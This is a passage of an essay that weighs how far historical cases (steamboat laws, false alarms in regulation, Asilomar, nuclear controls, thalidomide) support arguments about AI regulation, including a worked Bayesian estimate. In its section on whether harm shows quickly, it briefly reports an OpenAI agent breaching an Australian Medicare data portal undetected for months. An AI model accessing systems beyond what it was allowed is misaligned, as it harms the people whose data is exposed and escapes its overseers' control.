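Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect on boat safety. The number of people killed each year rose by two-thirds after the law, so a newspaper reader of the 1840s would have thought it had failed. But people were travelling nearly five times as far, and the risk of travelling a given distance fell by two-thirds, which a defender of the law could have called a success. Boats had already been getting safer before 1838, and they continued to do so at about the same pace.

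The 1852 law did make a difference. To estimate how many explosions there would have been without it, the economists extended the earlier trend. They projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853, but the actual figure was 2.2. By 1860 the projection had fallen to 3.7, while the actual figure was still 2.2. Boats in 1853 were already safer than the projection for 1860, so the law seems to have brought the improvement forward by at least seven years.

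Other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before 1852, many boats fitted a separate pump, called a "doctor", that kept feeding water to the boilers when the boat stopped. The earlier pumps ran off the main shaft and stopped with the boat, so the water level could fall dangerously low at the dock. Boats also got better gauges and stronger boiler heads, and fewer of them had five or more owners, which may have made crews easier to supervise.

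The economists checked for this by pretending the law had started in other years. They found no sudden improvement in 1848 or 1850, which suggests the new equipment does not explain the drop. Congress also tends to act after unusually bad years, and better years usually follow anyway, but a lower explosion rate that lasts eight years is hard to attribute to luck. Comparing passenger boats with freight boats would be a better test, because freight boats stayed under the weak 1838 rules for many years.

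Anecdotes from the time conflict on whether the 1852 Act made steamboats safer. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* stated that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months under the Act, and that more than 500 people had died in the same months a year earlier. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* complained of "a great number" of accidents since the law took effect, and reported that a burst flue on a New York steamboat had killed seven.

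The figures stop in 1860, five years before the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons, exploded near Memphis. The explosion probably killed more than 1,700 people, about three times the toll of all boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. Adding the *Sultana* to the figures would make the 1852 law look like a failure. But its boiler had been repaired poorly and illegally, and corrupt army contracts encouraged overloading, so the disaster is better evidence about enforcement than about the test. Without a later series of death rates, nobody can say how much the 1871 law helped.

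The steamboat story is less familiar because it does not clearly support either side. Lindsey lists all three laws as regulation that failed to prevent harm, but writes in the same note that the 1852 law made the industry safer. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research did more for safety than federal rules. They did not test this, and the Franklin Institute's report had few readers until the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a summary in 1849. A fair one-sentence version is that a vague law had no measurable effect, a specific one probably saved hundreds of lives, and the boats were getting safer anyway.

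### Counting missed warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume describes 14 hazards whose early warnings were missed, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had acted on a warning that proved wrong, but received no suitable examples. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds more hazards, and according to PreventionWeb five of its stories are about quick responses that worked. These books show that governments can ignore good evidence for decades. They can't show how often this happens, because the editors looked for cases in which it had.

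Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tried to count false alarms. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a danger and taken measures against it, and later evidence had given at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the danger did not exist. They judged the evidence by international scientific reviews first, then national ones, then journal articles.

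The table counts, by category, all the cases listed in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the agency's second volume.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles vaccine and autism |
| The critics looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
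| Removing one danger would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms involved restrictions on a product. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists now think the mechanism does not occur in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills germs, long after reviews had found it safe for consumers.

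In the other two cases the government did too much of something else. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, it set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine, and some died from side effects. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture got farmers to plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.

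Hansen and Tickner found four real false alarms among 88 alleged ones. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not stop governments from taking precautions. But a few critics of regulation supplied most of the list, and a single 1998 publication by Lieberman and Kwon is cited for 28 of the cases. The figure of four in 88 therefore measures how often these critics were right rather than how often regulators were wrong. The list also omits the rules on gene splicing in laboratory research, which have a better claim to be a false alarm than most of the cases it includes.

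The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers called many highly uncertain dangers "real", for example by treating a statistical link as proof of cause. Their list of real dangers includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which food regulators in America and Europe allow. The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. If all of them turned out to be false alarms, false alarms would rise from under 5 per cent of the 88 cases to 41 per cent (36 cases). Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

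The definition of a false alarm is a bigger problem, because it leaves out most of what opponents of regulation complain about. Under it, a rule against a real danger cannot be a false alarm, however much the rule costs. Traction engines killed people and untested drugs harm patients, so neither the Red Flag Act nor the 1962 drug law would count. Bendectin is on the list, but the researchers rejected it because no government had banned it.

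Hansen and Tickner reject the nuclear power case partly because reactors are expensive, which is odd because high cost is not a danger to the public. Their better reason is that the halt in reactor orders was largely economic.

Nobody has counted missed warnings by the same method, so the claim that they far outnumber false alarms compares cases chosen by people worried about hazards with cases listed by people worried about regulation. The 88 cases still show that many familiar complaints about needless regulation are wrong or unproven, so each is worth checking before citing it in a debate.

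### California's cases and Mueller's reply

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate the most capable AI models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), drew heavily on history. Its main analogies were tobacco, climate change and internet security, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. The experts concluded from these cases that early decisions about a technology are hard to undo and that the chance to make them rarely lasts long.

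Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, attacked the March 2025 draft on the website of the Internet Governance Project. The draft described a missed opportunity to secure the internet in about 1975. Its main example of the consequences was the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the network in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. Mueller replied that in 1975 there was no Internet Protocol, there were hardly any personal computers, and nobody expected a research project to become a public network. The draft's evidence of an early warning included a 1976 article about 339 computer crimes, none of which could have involved the internet. In his view, the experts had projected present knowledge onto the past and imagined regulators who did not exist.

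Mueller is right about 1975, but he goes too far when he suggests that nobody could have seen the problem coming. A 1972 study for the US Air Force had already described a type of flaw that the Morris worm later used, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. Engineers could have acted on that warning. It is much less clear that a government agency would have helped, because American officials were trying to limit strong encryption at the time. An agency in charge of the early internet might have made it less secure.

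Mueller is also confident that telephone companies and authoritarian governments would have taken control of any early internet regulation. His evidence is OSI, a set of government-backed networking standards that lost out to the internet's own. But OSI was a rival network design, so its failure is weak evidence of how a few security requirements would have affected the internet. He accepts that people can anticipate problems three or four years ahead, which would cover many of the AI rules now in dispute.

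His objection doesn't apply to tobacco, because nobody needed to predict the future. By the early 1960s cigarette companies' own scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, but the companies hid it and denied the link in public for decades. That makes tobacco a good argument for requiring AI developers to disclose what they know about their models' dangers, which California did in SB 53 a few months later.

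The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June, took account of public comments, according to Governor Newsom's office (2025), but it still uses the early internet to show that first choices last. The weakness of its examples is that tobacco, climate change and internet security are all cases of acting too late. Anyone who looks back from a disaster will find a warning that somebody ignored. To judge how much weight a warning deserves, the experts also needed cases in which people acted on an alarming sign and were wrong, such as the swine flu vaccination of 1976. The history of steamboats is evidence against the claim that early chances rarely last, since Congress legislated three times in 33 years, although Section 230, which Congress has barely changed since 1996, supports it.

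### What a fair sample would look like

Choosing cases by hand can produce a pattern that isn't there. The political scientist David Vogel had argued that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than Europe's until about 1990, and that the two then swapped places. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, tested this by drawing 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878 they had compiled from the literature, and scoring how strictly each side regulated them from 1970 to 2004. Only five showed the swap. For a third of the risks, America and Europe were equally strict throughout.

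The two studies agreed on nearly all the cases that both examined, so Vogel had not got his facts wrong. He had studied well-known cases, which were unusual. With a sample of 100, the true share of risks that swapped is probably between 2 and 11 per cent, which is still far too small to support his general claim.

Researchers could do something similar for new technologies. They would need to build the list from sources written before anyone knew the outcomes, such as old newspapers, patent records and parliamentary debates, so that coffee had the same chance of selection as asbestos. They would draw cases at random and define harm, success and "early rule" in advance. For each case they would record the rule's drawbacks as well as what it prevented, and look for a place or product that the rule did not cover, like the freight boats of the 1850s. The people scoring the cases should not know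 which results would help which side in the argument over AI.

This would take a lot of work. Wiener and colleagues scored only the official standards for their 100 risks, not how well officials enforced them or what effects they had. They and others have since started studying a random sample of 30, few enough to examine each in more depth. Even a perfect random sample would miss some of the harm that opponents of regulation care about most. Company records might reveal a product like Bendectin that a firm abandoned, but no list can include a product that nobody invented because a rule discouraged people from trying.

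## How much a sound tale can show about AI

A tale may pass the first four questions, meaning that the events happened, the rule caused the outcome, the outcome was worse than the likely alternative, and the teller chose the case fairly. The teller still has to show that AI resembles the historical case in the respect that matters.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, people who draw an analogy first line up what two situations have in common, then carry over other features of the familiar situation to the new one as "candidate inferences". Someone who notices that nuclear reactors and AI models could both cause rare disasters may infer that AI needs a licensing agency, since reactors have one. The likeness is a reason to consider the idea, but the idea still needs testing.

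### Johnson and Munich

Political scientists have studied historical analogies most closely in decisions about war. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to explain why the United States fought in Vietnam. He found that leaders reason with analogies, often badly, as well as using them to sell decisions they have already made.

The most damaging analogy was Munich, the 1938 meeting at which Britain's prime minister gave in to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note that President Lyndon Johnson wrote to himself while deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." The comparison implied that the stakes were high, that fighting was right and that force would work. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was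 not another Munich.

Khong thinks analogies tend to mislead because people focus on the similarities and overlook the differences. The Munich analogy is also weak because nobody knows whether Hitler would have backed down if Britain had stood firm, so anyone who cites it can supply the ending that suits their argument. Omar Al Olama did much the same when he assumed that earlier printing would have kept the Middle East ahead in learning.

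Trying to avoid a past mistake can also lead to a new one. Kramer and Muttreja (2022), in *International relations*, summarise Harold James's study of the financial crises of 1931, 1997 and 2008. In each case the response looked successful at first, but the effort to avoid past mistakes opened the way to the next crisis. A legislator determined not to repeat Section 230, or the Red Flag Act, runs the same risk.

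Tales persuade people. For *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. The share who thought he had chosen the best strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points when he justified the policy with a historical analogy. Analogies worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. The effect may be a different size for AI policy, but a politician can get about as much support from a tale as from an expert assessment, and a tale is much easier to produce.

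### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help officials use history better. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes their main method. Before discussing what to do, officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they list the likenesses and differences between the two cases. May advised groups to keep talking until they could name at least three of each.

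Neustadt and May's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and the comparison helped turn him against the strike. They also considered the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but dropped both as less instructive. But Neustadt and May chose this case because it had gone well, and Kennedy's team did not have their checklist. The case therefore illustrates careful comparison but does not prove that their method improves decisions.

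A historical case can resemble AI in many ways and still be a poor guide to regulating it. AI models and thalidomide both came from private companies, spread quickly through many countries and led to calls for stricter law, but none of these similarities helps to decide whether a government review would catch a dangerous model. Frances Kelsey's caution worked because doctors abroad discovered the birth defects while she waited. The comparison with AI depends on whether people would similarly discover a model's dangers during its review.

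### How AI compares with four older technologies

Vermeer compared four technologies that people propose as models for governing AI. The table gives Vermeer's ratings, except for the last column, which applies the same questions to AI in December 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
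| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes for the best models, no for adapting open ones |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not finished models |

None of the older technologies matches AI in every row. Some of the ratings also depend on the date. Vermeer rates genetic engineering as having no military use, based on policy at the time of Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was already working on biological weapons then.

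Vermeer matches costly, dangerous AI to nuclear controls and low-risk AI to the internet's approach. For the hardest case, AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer warns against repeating the encryption export controls and prefers something closer to the norms that biologists built around gene splicing. AI in 2026 includes all three kinds, so two people can cite different precedents and both be right about the systems they have in mind.

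### Who does the work

Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 moratorium, explained in a 2008 article why it would be hard to repeat. Most scientists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s were at public institutions, he wrote, so they could meet and speak freely. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, which reports Berg's article, adds that most AI scientists work for private companies, some of which keep their methods secret.

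In an earlier essay, *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that a similar conference could settle disputes over stem cells or genetically modified crops. He thought such disputes were "often beset with economic self-interest" and with moral conflicts that were nearly impossible to resolve. In the 1970s, by contrast, scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before lasting opposition could form.

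AI shares only one of these advantages, since some of its leading scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have warned of its dangers. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026). Campaign groups on both sides of the regulation debate now take part in elections.

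Berg's contrast is a serious objection to copying Asilomar, because the moratorium relied on scientists agreeing to stop. It does little to weaken the aviation or drug tales, because aircraft makers and drug companies were private firms with money at stake, and the law bound them whether or not they agreed.

The same contrast comes up in arguments about nuclear weapons, which governments controlled from the start. People often add that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to cooperate and that AI has had no such shock, but Röhrlich calls this account of Hiroshima too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy doubted that anyone could stop the weapons spreading, and it took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international authority. A disaster may help produce an agreement, but on this evidence it doesn't do so quickly.

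### Speed of change

AI is changing faster than any of the technologies in the seven tales did. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and found that the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5 per cent of them. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent.

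The rapid change in AI strengthens the most useful part of the Red Flag tale. The 1865 definition of a locomotive took about two decades to become absurd, but a definition of a dangerous AI model could go out of date within a year or two. That supports rules that officials can revise, like those under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, rather than no rules. Rapid change also makes it harder to copy drug approval, in which a company may spend years on trials of a product that stays the same throughout.

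*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Early works tended to focus on the 1940s, when scientists were first trying to control the atom, while recent ones more often look at later treaties and inspections. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

### Number of uses

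The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, so a company knows what its trials have to show. AI models aren't limited to a set list of uses. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026), and they use the same few models for very different work. A regulator could hardly ask a developer to prove that a model is effective at everything. It could ask for tests of a few named dangers, as Dario Amodei proposes, because those tests don't depend on what most customers do with the model.

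Röhrlich disputes the claim, common among critics of the nuclear comparison, that peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology are easy to tell apart, unlike those of AI. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved a dispute about where the line was, and governments drew it through long political and technical negotiations. AI has far more uses to sort through, but it is not the only technology without an obvious line.

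### Control of a physical input

Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because nobody can make one without enriched uranium or plutonium. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Only a few companies can make the best ones, and training the largest models takes huge numbers of them. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, contrast the vast industrial sites of the wartime atomic bomb project with gene splicing, which scientists could do at a laboratory bench in a city. Training a leading AI model is more like the bomb project, while adapting a finished model is more like gene splicing.

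Hatz reports two limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find it harder to detect hidden ones. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone who gets its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy it without repeating the training. Someone who steals the weights has the finished model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium.

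Events in 2026 confirm both limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers that contain the company's chips (*3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, PBS News, December 2026). A month earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka ranks ahead of all other downloadable models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Controls on chips could still limit who trains the most powerful models, but they would do much less to limit who uses a model already released.

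### Whether harm shows quickly and can be undone

Thalidomide injured babies in ways that any doctor could see. Doctors took about four years to trace the injuries to the drug, but companies could then withdraw it. Some harm from AI is as easy to see, but much of it is visible only to the developer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The thalidomide tale therefore supports reporting rules at least as well as it supports review before release.

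The thalidomide story supports a short review of AI models only if tests can find the danger. Kelsey's review did not reveal the drug's birth defects, which came to light through its use abroad. If a developer releases a model everywhere on the same day, an American reviewer has no earlier foreign cases to learn from.

Whether anyone can undo the harm depends on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic could withdraw two models within days of the Commerce Department's order in June, because customers reached them through the company's own computers. Moonshot cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Releasing weights is less like selling a drug than like letting engineered bacteria escape, which the Asilomar scientists feared.

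Vermeer connects this to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't see what harm it will do, and by the time they can, it is hard to change. People usually cite the dilemma to argue for acting early, but laws are also hard to reverse, and Congress has barely amended Section 230 in thirty years. The dilemma is a stronger argument for acting early on released weights, which nobody can take back, than on models that a company can switch off.

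### What one accurate case can do

One case is enough to refute a claim that something always or never happens. The claim that scientists never pause their own research is false because biologists did so in 1974, and aviation grew under federal licensing, so such licensing doesn't always stop an industry from growing. But careful people say "usually" or "too often", and a single counterexample doesn't refute those claims.

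A case can also reveal a mechanism that people might not have thought of. Aidinoff and Kaiser give a good example from 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission, in case it helped Germany build a bomb. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed that papers on fission were disappearing from an American journal. They took this as confirmation that the subject mattered, and pressed their own government harder to take it seriously.

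Nobody planning to keep AI research secret should ignore that story. But it does not show how often secrecy backfires, or that it would with AI. Finding out would require checking whether rival laboratories watch each other's publications closely enough to notice a gap, and whether they would learn anything new from it.

Third, a sound tale can suggest a design for regulation. The Air Commerce Act required publication of the causes of accidents, and AI regulators could try a similar rule, whether or not that requirement was what made flying safer. Even a failed plan can be useful. Hatz describes the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on it, but people now cite the report to show that serious officials once considered giving up a national monopoly. This makes a similar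 proposal for AI easier to discuss, though no more likely to work.

Hatz concludes that comparing two very different technologies can still be valuable, because the differences help explain why an old policy would fail. That is fair, but Hatz's review counts the ways authors use nuclear history, not how often their advice turns out to be good. It also left out works that made no recommendations about AI, so it probably would have excluded a historian who concluded that the nuclear past had nothing to offer.

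A single case cannot show how often something happens, and even a few cases show little. After studying nuclear weapons, biotechnology and forensic science, Aidinoff and Kaiser write that self-policing by experts is "never enough" to keep the public's trust. Their cases fit the claim, which may well be right. But if self-policing fell short in only 37 per cent of all cases, three cases drawn at random would still all show it falling short about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Aidinoff and Kaiser did not draw theirs at random, so their three cases tell us even less about how often it happens than a random sample would.

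### What a tale is worth in numbers

An invented example, with made-up numbers, shows how far a tale should move somebody's opinion. A reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a proposed AI rule will do more harm than good. An opponent of the rule then tells the reader an accurate tale about an old rule that did more harm than good.

A tale about a bad rule from the past should change a reader's mind about a new rule only if the reader was more likely to hear it if the new rule is harmful. The reader is only slightly more likely to hear it in that case, because opponents look for a good story either way and history contains plenty of bad rules. If the chance of hearing such a tale is, for example, 90 per cent when the new rule is harmful and 75 per cent when it is not, the *likelihood ratio* is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2.

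The reader writes the starting view as odds of 40 to 60 and multiplies the first number by the ratio. That gives 48 to 60, and 48 ÷ (48 + 60) is about 44 per cent, so the tale has raised the reader's estimate by about four points.

Now suppose researchers compare many old rules, chosen fairly, and find that those like the proposed one mostly did harm. This result is much less likely if the new rule is good, so the ratio might be 3. The odds become 120 to 60, a probability of about 67 per cent.

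AI may not resemble the technologies in the comparison. If it does not, the result is equally likely whether or not the new rule is harmful, so it is no evidence either way. The last row of the table assumes a 50 per cent chance that AI resembles them, and a 40 per cent chance of the same result if it does not.

| What the reader learns | Chance of learning it if the rule is harmful | Chance if it is not | Ratio | New estimate |
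|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate tale | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 44% |
| A fair comparison of many cases | 60% | 20% | 3 | 67% |
| The same comparison, with an even chance that AI is different | 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 53% |

The reader lost 14 points to doubts about how closely the tale resembles AI, more than three times the points gained from the tale itself. Someone who has seen a good historical study should therefore still examine how well the case compares with AI.

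A supporter of the rule can reply with an accurate tale of similar quality, which divides the odds by 1.2 and returns the reader's estimate to 40 per cent. Ten independent tales with a ratio of 1.2 would multiply the odds by about 6.2 and raise the estimate from 40 to roughly 80 per cent, but the tales in this debate are not independent, so repetition adds very little. Yann LeCun heard about the calligraphers from Al Olama, so his retelling of that detail adds almost no evidence.

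A tale is stronger evidence when it goes against the teller's interests. LeCun opposes restricting access to AI, so he had little reason to mention that regulation helped make aeroplanes safe. Someone who already wanted an FAA for AI would have mentioned it anyway.

### Whether there is anything else to go on

The best defence of historical analogies is that people can't do without them. Donato quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". Even a careful forecast about AI, including the reader's 40 per cent, rests on what has happened before.

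The death rates of steamboat passengers and samples of regulated risks are better historical evidence about how rules work than any one story. The recent history of AI itself is also evidence. Khong's advice about the Munich analogy applies well to debates about AI. He says leaders should decide whether to go to war from the facts of the case, their principles and the law, without the analogy.

People who have to decide before good evidence exists can at least use several old cases at once. The law professor Ellen Goodman points out that people want to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, consumer products, medicines or pollution, and she expects lawmakers to borrow from many of these without committing to one. Aidinoff and Kaiser likewise recommend looking at several cases and at how each fails to fit. But somebody with enough precedents to choose from can find support for anything, so this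 works only if people decide which features matter before they look for cases that have them.

Neustadt and May have a question for this situation, named after Russell Alexander, a doctor who asked in 1976, while officials were planning the swine flu vaccinations, what new evidence would change their minds. Anyone arguing about AI rules can answer it in advance. New York's RAISE Act will soon start to produce reports of safety incidents. A supporter could say now that a year of reports nobody acted on would count against the law, and an opponent could say that a year of reports that led developers to fix dangerous faults would count in its favour.
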